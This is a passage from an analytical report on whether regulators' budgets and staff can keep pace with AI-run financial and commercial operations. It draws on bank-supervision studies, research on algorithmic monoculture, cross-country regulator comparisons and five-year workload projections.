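The later paper finds that the hours supervisors spent rose almost one for one with assets, with an elasticity of 0.96, or about 0.82 if the calculation allows for a separate jump in hours at banks above $10 billion. The hours needed to keep a bank's risk of distress constant rise more slowly, with an elasticity of 0.52 when distress means severe stress, 0.60 when it means outright failure and 0.76 when it means very low profits, though the last is not clearly below 1. Large banks therefore need fewer hours of supervision per dollar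 of assets, but supervisors worry so much more about them that they use the hours saved to supervise them more closely. The final version, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in the *Journal of Finance*, again reports large economies of scale. The 2016 estimate of 0.62 is close to the later work's roughly 0.6 by coincidence, since the first measures hours spent and the second measures hours needed.

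The largest banks in the data are roughly a thousand times the size of the smallest. Across that range, an elasticity of 0.6 means 63 times the oversight work, and one of 0.96 means about 760 times.

The hours supervisors spend on a bank depend on its risk as well as its size. In the 2021 paper, a bank with the middle rating of 3 gets 3.7 times the hours of an equally large bank with the best rating, 1, and a bank rated 5 gets 6.4 times. Even so, the model implies that supervisors respond about 30 percent less strongly to risk than they would if they gave every bank's chance of distress the same weight.

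During the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Fed's supervisory work outgrew its staff. The staff grew by about half, but only gradually, while banks became riskier and new firms such as Goldman Sachs came under the Fed's supervision. For a given size and rating, supervisory hours at banks with less than $10 billion in assets fell by over 20 percent after 2008, and hours at larger banks rose by about 90 percent relative to those at the smaller banks. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this shift lowered the yearly risk of severe stress by 0.12 percentage points at large banks and raised it by 1.1 points at small ones, for an average increase of 0.9 points across all banks.

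The shift may still have been justified. The rise shrinks to 0.02 points when banks are weighted by assets, and the failure of a very large bank can harm the whole economy. The more basic problem was a shortage of supervisory hours. The paper estimates that bank distress would have been about 10 percent lower during the crisis and its immediate aftermath if the Fed had already reached its 2014 staffing level in 2007.

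### Bank assets and AI decisions

Assets are a poor proxy for the number of decisions an AI system makes. A bank can double its assets by making loans twice as large, and it can have AI make a thousand times as many decisions about small loans, credit limits or customers' complaints while barely changing its balance sheet. The study also measures success by whether banks stay financially sound, but a sound bank may still wrongly refuse thousands of applicants.

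The economies of scale in bank supervision may not carry over to AI-run operations. Eisenbach and colleagues say that these savings could arise partly because larger banks are inherently safer, for instance because they spread their assets more widely. A lender that runs every decision through one model has less of that protection. Fed supervisors could also rely on large banks' internal controls, but an AI-run lender can increase its lending a thousandfold without strengthening its controls.

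In the 2016 paper, the hours supervisors spent on a bank did not clearly rise with its number of employees when its assets stayed the same. A bank that replaces its staff with AI may therefore need about as much supervision as before.

### One model at many firms

By Ashby's law, an overseer needs more responses when operations can go wrong in more distinct ways, so the work of oversight depends partly on whether AI makes firms more alike or more varied. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture."

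Monoculture can greatly reduce an overseer's work. Checking 50 lenders against a 0.1 percent limit takes 150,000 files if each has its own model, but only 3,000 if they all rent the same model and use it in the same way. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes follow directly from one algorithm's ranking. When employers use different algorithms, who gets a job depends on how all the rankings interact, and even on the order in which the employers hire.

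The pymetrics data illustrate this advantage. Because one vendor's models had scored every applicant, Bommasani and colleagues could work out how each would have done at every position, which nobody could do with human recruiters. They found that every applicant would have passed at least one model, but 4 percent of those who actually applied to ten positions failed at all ten, more than chance would explain.

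Firms in a monoculture share an algorithm, so they make the same mistakes at the same time. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that these correlated errors can reduce overall welfare even if the shared algorithm is better than every alternative each firm has.

Correlated errors change when an overseer's work arrives. Say each of 50 lenders has a 2 percent chance per year of a serious model failure. If their models are independent, the overseer can expect about one failure a year, and five or more in the same year only about once in 300 years. If they share one model, there are no failures in most years, but about once in 50 years the model fails at all 50 lenders together. The average number of failures is the same, but the overseer of the shared model needs either a large reserve of staff or a remedy that works for everyone at once, such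 as an order to the vendor. The overseer may also notice the problem later, because supervisors look for firms that differ from their peers, and a fault in a shared model makes no firm stand out.

Critics of monoculture also fear that it will cause the same people to be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one, and a candidate who narrowly loses at one firm may be the next firm's first choice. They accept that the result changes if firms take everyone above a fixed score. Lending is closer to that case, since a lender can often approve everyone who meets its standard. A borrower whom the shared model underrates could then be rejected by all 50 lenders.

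Using different vendors reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

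Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which 20 firms each chose a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had judged applicants independently. An overseer of 50 lenders could therefore have to examine each lender's model separately, even though the models are similar enough to make the same mistakes.

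### Updates, personalisation and interacting agents

A new version of a model can be just as accurate as the old one and still treat individuals differently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that many tasks have a large number of equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions for the same person. If an examiner found no problems in a sample of a lender's decisions last week and the lender then updates its model, the examiner can't assume the result still holds, even if the lender reports that accuracy is unchanged.

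Examiners may not have to start again with each update, though. If the lender's model always gives the same answer to the same application, the overseer can run each new version on the 3,000 files its examiners have already read, and they can read only the files whose decisions changed. If 2 percent change, they read 60 files per update, or about 3,100 over a year of weekly updates. Adding the original 3,000 still leaves far fewer than the 156,000 they would read if they started again each time. The method works only while new applicants resemble the old ones, and the overseer has to keep the test files secret so that the lender can't tune its model to them. It works less well for a customer service chatbot, which may word every answer differently.

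Personalisation can create groups much faster than updates do. If an AI system adjusts ten yes-or-no features of each loan, sampling 3,000 loans for each of the 1,024 combinations would take about 3 million files. But the examiner needs all those samples only if faults depend on the full combination. If a fault comes from a single feature, such as a misleading way of presenting the price, every loan in the sample provides evidence about all ten features. If each feature is on for half of the loans, 6,000 files would include about 3,000 with any given feature on and 3,000 with it off. Checking for faults that arise from pairs of features would take about 12,000 files. The number of files needed to check personalised decisions therefore depends mostly on how many features have to combine to cause harm, which the overseer may not know in advance.

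Interacting agents are harder to check by sampling, because each action may be acceptable even when their combined effect is not. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that small defects in a widely used model can spread to all the systems built on it, and that failures can spread between connected systems. They reason by analogy with power grids and other complex systems, and don't estimate how often AI systems would fail in these ways.

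*When Shippers Become Algorithms* studies a freight market where AI agents act for the shippers and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their actions. On the first day the agents make extremely similar choices, as earlier work on monoculture would predict. Whether their choices stay similar depends on the market's institutions, not on the models. An examiner who tested only the model would therefore learn little about how the market will behave after the first day.

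To check for failures of this kind, an examiner has to review whole days of trading instead of single decisions, and a year has only about 250 trading days. Even if examiners reviewed every day perfectly and found no chain of failures, they could conclude only that such failures occur on fewer than 1.2 percent of days, or about three days a year, by the rule of three. More examiners wouldn't lower that limit. The overseer would have to wait for more trading days, and by then the firms might well have replaced their agents.

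## How is a regulator's capacity measured against the industry it oversees?

Oversight capacity is hard to measure directly, so governments and researchers usually compare a regulator's money or staff with the size of something else. The budget-to-revenue ratio is a regulator's annual budget divided by the annual revenue of the activity it regulates. A regulator that spends $10 million a year overseeing a $10 billion industry has a ratio of 0.1 percent. Budget per unit of GDP divides the budget by the output of the whole economy. Staff per million people compares the regulator's headcount with the population, and staff per industry employee compares it with the industry's workforce. Coverage is the share of firms, systems or decisions that an overseer examines in a given period.

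Of these measures, only coverage describes how much checking regulators do. The others describe what goes into oversight, and they can be badly misleading when AI takes over an industry's decisions.

### Comparing countries

Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, compared the regulators of stock and bond markets around the world by staff relative to population and budget relative to GDP. They used 2005 figures, mostly from an annual handbook of financial supervisors. Many countries have a single regulator for banking, insurance and securities, so Jackson and Roe had to separate out the securities share. They used the breakdown in annual reports where there was one, which gave them staff figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34. For a larger sample of up to 53 countries, they assumed that the remaining regulators divided their resources in the typical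 proportion.

The United States had 23.75 securities regulators per million people and spent $83,232 per billion dollars of GDP. Britain was close, at 19.04 and $80,902, while Germany had only 4.43 and $12,903. Canada had nearly 39 regulators per million people, more than four times as many as Spain, although their economies were similar in size.

Jackson and Roe were responding to La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, who in 2006 had measured public enforcement by what the law said. Their index scored regulators on independence from the government and on powers to investigate, issue orders and seek criminal penalties. Countries with high scores didn't consistently have larger stock markets, but countries with strong disclosure rules and easier private lawsuits did. The three economists concluded that the role of public enforcement was modest at best, and the World Bank gave governments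 similar advice.

Jackson and Roe objected that regulators may not use the powers the law gives them. France scored 0.77 on the legal index, well above average, but its regulator's budget relative to GDP was about a third of the average. A second legal index, by some of the same economists, hardly correlated with the first, which suggests that at least one of them was a poor measure of enforcement.

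They then repeated the earlier analysis with regulators' budgets and staff. Each regression predicted the size of a country's stock market, measured in one of four ways, while adjusting for national wealth, shareholders' rights and the quality of the courts. When a regression included both a resource measure and the legal index, the resource measure was statistically significant in seven of eight cases and the index in one. Resources also predicted market size about as well as disclosure rules did, and better than rules on private lawsuits.

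An increase of one standard deviation in the regulator's budget was associated with a near doubling of the average country's stock market relative to GDP. But one standard deviation was about $109,000 per billion dollars of GDP, which is more than the average budget, and a few unusual places contributed a lot to the result. Hong Kong and Luxembourg have very large financial sectors and very well-funded regulators. Nigeria's reported budget was so high that Jackson and Roe suspected a misplaced decimal point. Across all their samples, the resource measures were significant in 96 percent of the standard regressions, 71 percent when they capped extreme values, and 50 percent when they used a method that gives outliers less weight. Under that last method, disclosure rules were significant in 63 percent of regressions.

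Jackson and Roe expect causation to run both ways, since people who own shares press governments to protect them, and they don't claim to have shown that bigger budgets cause bigger markets. But they note that Congress cut the funding of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) during the 1990s boom and raised it after the Enron scandal, so budgets don't simply follow the market upwards. Their results concern the size of markets and don't show whether larger budgets make firms obey the rules.

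Their most useful finding for oversight capacity may be that legal powers and resources are distinct. They also found that larger economies tend to spend less on securities regulation relative to GDP, which they attribute to economies of scale. A low ratio in a large economy may therefore not be a concern. If the workload elasticity is 0.6, as in some of the estimates for banks, an industry ten times the size needs about four times the oversight (10^0.6 ≈ 4). The regulator's budget could then fall by 60 percent relative to industry revenue without any loss of quality.

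### Comparing decades

According to Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, Britain had one financial regulator for roughly every 11,000 people employed in finance in 1980, and one for every 300 in 2011. Almost all of the change came from hiring regulators, whose number rose nearly fortyfold from fewer than 80 in 1979, while employment in finance barely grew.

The same speech reports that the main federal regulators in the United States had about 4,500 staff in 1935, or one for every three banks, and about 18,500 by 2012, or three for every bank. The ratio rose ninefold, but staff only quadrupled. The rest of the increase came from a fall in the number of banks, which these figures imply went from about 13,500 to about 6,200. When two banks merge, the number of regulators per bank rises even though nobody has hired an examiner and the customers still need the same protection.

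Haldane and Madouros, who worked at the Bank of England, were not celebrating the increase. They pointed out that no regulator had predicted the financial crisis, and argued that rules and reporting had become too complex. British banks' regulatory returns had about 150 entries in 1974 and more than 7,500 by 2012, a fiftyfold rise. Measured by entries in a single bank's return, then, each supervisor had slightly more to read than before, despite the fortyfold growth in staff. (The comparison is rough, since it ignores changes in the number of banks and in how often they report.)

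Budgets and staff numbers can also give different impressions of the same regulators. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget* tracks American federal agencies that develop and enforce regulation. They employed a little over 57,000 people in 1960 and would have employed almost 279,000 under the budget proposed for 2017. Over the same period, their inflation-adjusted spending rose from $3 billion to $61 billion. Staff grew about fivefold and spending about twentyfold, so spending per employee roughly quadrupled. Some of the extra money may have bought tools that let each person check more, and some may have gone to pay or contractors, but the totals don't separate these uses.

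### What regulators have now

The table below gives recent figures for Britain's FCA, the SEC, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition in the United States. For comparison, it also includes figures for all the federal agencies in the George Washington University series. The FCA row shows actual spending, taken from its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026). The other rows show budget requests to Congress. The SEC's comes from testimony by its chairman, Atkins (2025), and the FTC's comes from the FTC itself.

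| Body | Budget | Staff | Budget per billion of GDP | Staff per million people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCA, 2025/26 | £826 million | 5,510 | £275,000 | 80 |
| SEC, fiscal 2026 | $2.149 billion | about 4,100 | $72,000 | 12 |
| FTC, fiscal 2027 | $427 million | 1,183 | $14,000 | 3.5 |
| All US federal regulatory agencies, fiscal 2021 | $79.8 billion | 288,409 | $3.5 million | 870 |

The last two columns use round figures for GDP (£3 trillion for Britain, $30 trillion for the United States now and $23 trillion in 2021) and population (69 million, 340 million and 332 million, respectively).

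On these numbers, the FCA has almost seven times as many staff per million people as the SEC. Most of that gap is probably because the FCA oversees consumer lending, insurance and payments as well as investment, while in the US other agencies do much of that work. When Jackson and Roe counted only securities regulation, the two countries were nearly level. The figure in the last row is larger still because the series counts border guards and airport security staff as regulators.

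The table uses GDP because regulated revenue is much harder to define. A bank that receives £100 million in interest and pays £60 million of it to depositors has revenue of either £100 million or £40 million. If its regulator spends £100,000 overseeing it, that is 0.1 percent of revenue on the first definition and 0.25 percent on the second. An insurer's revenue can similarly mean all premiums or premiums minus claims. If the 35,500 firms under the FCA had combined revenue of £300 billion, the FCA's budget would be about 0.28 percent of that revenue, and at £500 billion it would be about 0.17 percent.

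Regulators of AI itself have a further problem choosing the denominator. The European Union's AI Office supervises companies that develop general-purpose models. Its budget divided by those companies' revenue would be a reasonable measure of its capacity to check how they build and test the models. But a fault in a model can affect banks, hospitals and schools that pay very little for it, so the developers' revenue can be a poor guide to how much there is to oversee.

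Even the size of a regulator's budget can be uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026) puts the SEC's proposed budget for fiscal 2027 at $2.08 billion, down from $2.2 billion spent in 2025. Law firm Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026) puts the request at $1.9 billion. The two figures may include different sources of money, and the proposed cut is 5 percent or 11 percent depending on the comparison. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees American derivatives markets, requested $410 million, an increase of 12.3 percent, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC, CFTC*.

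An agency can lose staff even when its budget is steady. Atkins described the SEC's fiscal 2026 request as flat compared with the two previous years, yet it funded 447 fewer full-time posts, a cut of about a tenth. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), Congress's audit agency, found that about 18 percent of the SEC's employees left during fiscal 2025. If a recruit replaced an examiner with twenty years' experience, the SEC's headcount would not change, but the agency could do less for some time.

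Only part of a regulator's staff examines firms. About 60 percent of the FCA's employees work in supervision, policy, competition, authorisation, enforcement and market oversight, and the rest are mostly in operations, technology and support. The division that covers supervision, policy and competition has 1,811 people. Even if all of them supervised firms, each would have about 20 to oversee. At the SEC, examinations would receive $468.5 million in fiscal 2027, less than a quarter of the budget on either estimate of the total.

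### Coverage of firms

Coverage, the share of firms examined each year, is closer to what an overseer does. In fiscal 2016 the SEC examined 11 percent of its registered investment advisers, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC budget request could make it harder for agency to increase adviser examinations*. At that rate an average adviser would be examined about once in nine years. US law requires far more frequent examinations for insured banks, with a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if they are small, well capitalised and well managed. Even the longer interval amounts to yearly coverage of about 67 percent.

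The share of firms a regulator examines depends on the number of firms as well as on how hard examiners work. The SEC expected to examine 1,750 advisers in fiscal 2017 and 1,850 in fiscal 2018, but it forecast that this would be 13 percent of advisers in both years, presumably because it expected more to register. Jessica Magee, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, said in April 2026 that the SEC already had more registered firms than its staff could handle, and that a tighter budget could make new advisers wait longer for their first review.

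A coverage figure also means little without a definition of "examined". The FCA sent one-off requests for information to about 14,800 firms in 2025/26, some 42 percent of those it regulates. A request for one set of data is a much lighter check than an examiner's visit, so this figure does not show that the FCA covers four times as much of its industry as the SEC did. An overseer whose funding depends on coverage has a reason to do many short examinations instead of a few thorough ones.

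### When decisions multiply and revenue doesn't

In an invented example, 50 regulators with a budget of $10 million oversee an industry with 50,000 employees and $10 billion in revenue. The firms then hand most decisions to AI. They make a hundred times as many decisions, each about a smaller matter than before, and cut half their staff. Competition keeps revenue the same.

| | Before AI | After AI |
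| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator's budget | $10 million | $10 million |
| Industry revenue | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Budget-to-revenue ratio | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Industry employees per regulator | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of firms examined in a year | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Decisions per year | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Budget per decision | 10 cents | 0.1 cents |

The budget-to-revenue ratio and the coverage of firms are unchanged, and staff per industry employee has doubled, but the regulator has 99 percent less money for each decision. If AI also halved the industry's prices, and so its revenue, the budget-to-revenue ratio would double, and the regulator's capacity would appear to have doubled too.

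Budget per decision exaggerates the problem, though, because the work of oversight may grow more slowly than the number of decisions. The loss depends on the workload elasticity, e. If decisions rise a hundredfold, the work rises by a factor of 100^e, so an unchanged budget covers a share of it equal to

1 ÷ 100^e

of what it covered before. With an elasticity of 0, the regulator has lost nothing. At 0.6 it can do about 6 percent as much checking relative to need, and at 1 it can do 1 percent as much. Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI-run operations, but unless it is very close to 0, a stable budget-to-revenue ratio would conceal a large fall in capacity relative to need.

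Staff counts can also understate a regulator's capacity. The FCA reports that AI automation has cut the time for handling its simpler cases from up to four hours to about six minutes. An employee who spent the whole day on such cases could then handle up to 40 times as many, with no change in headcount.

### Measures that would work better

Jackson and Roe rejected measures of what a regulator achieves with its resources, such as fines and convictions, partly because few countries publish comparable data and partly because the numbers are ambiguous. A regulator may impose few fines because it is weak or because firms are too afraid of it to break the rules. The FCA secured 17 criminal convictions in 2025/26 and issued 2,329 warnings about unauthorised or potentially fraudulent firms and individuals, but nobody can tell whether those numbers are high or low without knowing how much misconduct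 there was.

Coverage of systems would be more informative than coverage of firms. To calculate it, an overseer needs a list of the AI systems in use that shows when each one changed and which firms share a model. It can then weight each system by the number of decisions it makes. If an industry has 1,000 systems and the overseer examines 50, simple coverage is 5 percent. If those 50 make 80 percent of all decisions, weighted coverage is 80 percent. Weighting by possible harm would be better, because a system that makes few decisions may decide who loses a home, but it requires an estimate of the harm each system could do.

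The figure also needs to account for model changes, because a lender may replace a model soon after examiners approve it. A regulator could report the share of each month's decisions that came from model versions it had examined. That share could be close to zero for a lender that updates its model weekly, even if examiners visit every year.

Time to detection is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery by the overseer. The harm done in that time depends on the speed of the operation:

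bad decisions before detection = decisions per day × share that are bad × days to detection

An overseer that finds faults as quickly as it did ten years ago may be allowing far more harm if lenders now make more loans a day, and its budget and coverage would not show this. If a fault spoils one loan in 1,000 and the overseer takes 90 days to find it, a lender that makes 100 loans a day will make nine bad loans in that time, and a lender that makes 100,000 a day will make 9,000. To keep the number at nine for the larger lender, the overseer would have to find the fault in a little over two hours.

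Overseers can measure detection time only for the faults they find, so an agency that quickly finds the obvious faults and misses every subtle one will report an excellent average. Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many faults have been missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's faults, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 15 faults are a quarter of the total, which must be about 60. Together the teams have found 30, so about 30 remain. Ecologists use this method to count fish, but in oversight it would probably underestimate the total, because both teams would tend to find the same easy faults. The overseer can also plant faults, for instance by slipping altered loan files into the material its examiners review, and record how many they catch and how quickly.

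AI spending per employee would show whether a regulator has tools on the same scale as the firms it oversees. The gap could be very wide. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or roughly $550,000 over 230 working days. The FCA spent £131.3 million on all information technology in 2025/26, or about £24,000 per employee. OpenAI is an extreme case because it develops the technology and doesn't pay list prices for its own models. An ordinary lender probably spends far less, but an agency that oversees AI developers has to understand the work of people who use AI on that scale.

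AI spending per employee is also a flawed measure. A lender that spends $1 million a year on AI and cuts its staff from 100 to ten goes from $10,000 per employee to $100,000, even if its AI does exactly what it did before. Comparing each side's total AI spending would avoid that problem, but changing prices are a problem for both measures. If the price of a given amount of AI work halves every year, an agency or firm with a constant AI budget gets eight times as much work from it after three years. Records of the work itself, such as how many loan files the agency's software reads and how many the lender's AI decides, would allow a better comparison than spending.

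## Can more money and staff keep pace?

More money and staff improve oversight, at least in American finance, where economists have measured the effect. They may be enough for a regulator that oversees only a handful of companies, such as the developers of the most advanced AI. But if AI-run operations doubled every year, a regulator might have to raise its budget by about half every year to keep up, and it would struggle to train staff that fast even if the legislature provided the money.

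### What extra money and staff achieve

A regulator with a larger budget can catch more offenders, which should deter others. This is hard to test because lawmakers often give regulators more money after a scandal, so the budget may also depend on the offences. In *Public Enforcement of Securities Market Rules*, Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014) studied the SEC from 1946 to 2010. They predicted its budget and enforcement record each year from those of the previous two years, to check whether changes in the budget came before or after changes in enforcement.

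The economists measured misconduct mainly by the number of injunctions the SEC sought, which are court orders to stop a violation or not to begin one. After an unexpected budget increase of one standard deviation, the number sought fell by 11 percent within five years and 14 percent within ten. When they also counted cases before the SEC's own judges, the declines were 9 and 13 percent.

Fewer injunctions could mean that firms behaved better or that the SEC went after fewer of them. Lohse and colleagues favour the first explanation, because investigations rose at first when the budget did. But enforcement counts can also change for reasons unrelated to compliance. The law firm Covington's *SEC focused on fraud as actions markedly declined in 2025* (2025) reports that the SEC brought 11.44 stand-alone actions a week in the last months of one chairman's term and 3.61 a week over the rest of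 the fiscal year, under new leadership. A fall in misconduct surely doesn't explain all of that two-thirds drop.

Studies of banks can measure risk more directly. Like Eisenbach and colleagues, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser relied on the extra attention that supervisors give the five largest banks in each Federal Reserve district in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2016). They estimate that a top-five bank gets 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than a bank of similar size outside the top five (Liberty Street Economics, *How Does Supervision Affect Banks?*, 2016). They matched top-five banks with other banks by size, complexity, type of lending and other features, and attributed the remaining differences to supervision.

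The top-five banks had problem-loan ratios roughly 15 to 25 percent lower than the banks they were matched with, yet they grew about as fast and earned about as much. A 20 percent increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10 percent fall in earnings volatility. The gap in risk was widest during downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. Hirtle and colleagues had no measure of how good the supervisors were, and they can't rule out that the top-five banks were safer for some other reason, such as facing less competition.

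In 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in five states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. Most of its supervisors refused to go, and the bank lost 37 of its 48 supervision staff, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. Nine of the 11 who moved were clerical or administrative workers, which left two supervisory agents for almost 500 thrifts.

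*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) compares these thrifts with others that operated under the same federal rules but kept their supervisors. The thrifts in the Dallas district raised the share of their assets in risky real estate by up to 5 percentage points more than the others did. The extra risk-taking stopped two years later, when examiners arrived from other parts of the country. By then the damage was serious, and the district's thrifts failed at a higher rate and at a higher cost to the government's insurance fund. Commercial banks that resembled the thrifts but had a different supervisor showed no such pattern, so the local economy probably doesn't explain the difference.

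Extra supervision can also have drawbacks. *Supervision Matters* (Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute, 2026) notes in a summary of recent research that earlier intervention at failing banks saves the deposit insurer money but tightens credit. All these studies estimate how more or less supervision affects a given set of firms. They give good reason to hire more supervisors, but they don't show that hiring can keep up with an industry that grows very fast.

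### A few hundred staff for a few developers

The case for hiring more oversight staff is strongest for the companies that develop the most advanced AI, because there are so few of them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many people a government would need to audit these companies. The estimate scales counts of audit staff at American public bodies in other industries to an advanced AI industry worth $25 billion a year.

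| Field | Public audit staff | Staff scaled to advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities, telecoms devices, accounting | 30 or fewer each | under 30 each |

Governments do more of the auditing themselves where the possible harm is great, the information is sensitive and a few firms dominate. Stein and colleagues think advanced AI fits that description and conclude that a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of auditors. Private auditors could do much of the less sensitive work under public supervision.

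Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is rough. The scaled numbers run from under 30 to 2,000, so the estimate depends heavily on which industry AI most resembles. The method also assumes that staffing needs are proportional to industry revenue, so if revenue grew tenfold, the aviation comparison would call for 6,000 to 9,000 people. Stein and colleagues assume about six firms when judging the industry's concentration, and expect that a surge of new developers, models or risks would require more auditors. A single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors.

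Governments have since built such bodies, with mixed results. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its parent department, DSIT. Staff are only part of the cost. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

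The European Union's AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024 it was due to have more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. Voss (2024) complained in *Getting serious about AI rules* that it had about 85 that December, of whom about 30 worked on the AI Act. By July 2026 it had 145, but only 34 worked in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The European Commission had proposed 38 more posts. The office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. A report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for that work alone by 2030.

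The American body is much smaller relative to the industry it watches. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), originally the AI Safety Institute, has access to developers and signed testing agreements with three of them in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But it receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November 2026 the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director, and it had stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear political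 interference with the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

Money would not solve all of the centre's problems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre has the right expertise but played only a peripheral part in the government's decisions to restrict exports of two Anthropic models.

A well-staffed AI institute could test the model that a lender rents, but its auditors wouldn't see which customers the lender targets, what data it feeds the model or how it handles complaints. Regulators would still have to check the firms that use AI, and the FCA alone regulates about 35,500.

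### A five-year projection

The growth rates in this projection are hypothetical. Suppose the operations a regulator oversees double every year and the workload elasticity is 0.62, one of the estimates from American bank supervision. The work of oversight then grows by a factor of 2^0.62 ≈ 1.54, or 54 percent, each year. Suppose also that the regulator's budget grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, which is close to the average for American federal regulatory agencies since 1960. After five years:

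workload = 2^(0.62 × 5) ≈ 8.6 times the original

budget = 1.05^5 ≈ 1.28 times the original

workload per unit of budget ≈ 8.6 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 6.7 times the original

A regulator with just enough capacity to do all the necessary work at the start could do about 15 percent of it after five years. If operations then stopped growing, the regulator's budget would have to grow 5 percent a year for another 39 years to catch up.

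More generally, if operations grow at a yearly rate g, the budget at a rate b, and the elasticity is e, workload per unit of budget after t years is

((1 + g)^e ÷ (1 + b))^t

times its original level. The table varies one rate at a time.

| Yearly growth of operations | Workload elasticity | Yearly growth of budget | Workload per unit of budget after five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 percent | 0.62 | 5 percent | 6.7 |
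| 50 percent | 0.62 | 5 percent | 2.8 |
| 25 percent | 0.62 | 5 percent | 1.6 |
| 8 percent | 0.62 | 5 percent | 1.0 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 5 percent | 25 |
| 100 percent | 0.4 | 5 percent | 3.1 |
| 100 percent | 0.07 | 5 percent | 1.0 |
| 100 percent | 0.62 | 24 percent | 2.9 |
| 100 percent | 0.62 | 54 percent | 1.0 |

Ordinary budget growth is enough if operations grow by no more than about 8 percent a year, as they do in many industries, or if the elasticity is very close to zero. Otherwise the budget has to grow much faster than usual.

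The 24 percent row matches one of the SEC's best periods for budget growth. The agency's budget rose from $830 million in 2007 to $1.6 billion in 2010, according to Lohse and colleagues, or about 24 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. Five years of such growth would still leave almost three times as much work per dollar. Britain's financial regulators grew rapidly for longer, with staff rising nearly fortyfold between 1979 and 2011, or about 12 percent a year. At an elasticity of 0.62, that staff growth would keep pace with operations growing by about 20 percent a year.

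A one-off budget increase doesn't help for long. If a legislature doubled the regulator's budget and then went back to 5 percent growth, the doubling would delay the shortfall in oversight by about 22 months.

The elasticity is the weakest number in the projection, since it comes from banks' assets, not AI decisions. Even for banks, its margin of error would put the result anywhere from 3 to 15. Yearly doubling is also a strong assumption, and no firm can sustain it forever. A lender, for example, eventually runs out of borrowers. But five years of doubling multiplies operations by only 32, far less than the thousandfold growth that AI could allow a single lender.

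### Finding and training the people

To keep up with yearly doubling, the FCA would have to grow from about 5,500 staff to about 47,000 in five years, if each employee did as much work as before. New examiners also take time to become useful. Bank Director reports that after the move to Dallas, the thrift regulator faced years of work to bring trainees up to the level of the senior examiners who had left. Kandrac and Schlusche report that 43 percent of the district's examiners were trainees in 1984, compared with 22 percent across all districts.

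A fast-growing regulator would end up in a similar position even with normal turnover. Suppose it grows by 54 percent a year and loses 10 percent of its staff annually. For every 100 people at the start of the year, it has to hire 64, so 64 of its 154 employees at the end of the year, or 42 percent, are new. If training takes two years, about two-thirds of the staff are trainees at any time, and each experienced examiner has two to teach. At 5 percent growth with the same losses, only 14 percent of the staff would be new.

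Hiring and training delays make the problem worse. If the regulator needs a year to get a post funded and filled, and two more to train the new examiner, the people it requests today will not be fully useful for three years. By then the workload will be 3.6 times as large, so the regulator has to ask for 3.6 times as many people as it needs now. Few legislatures would approve such a request based on a forecast.

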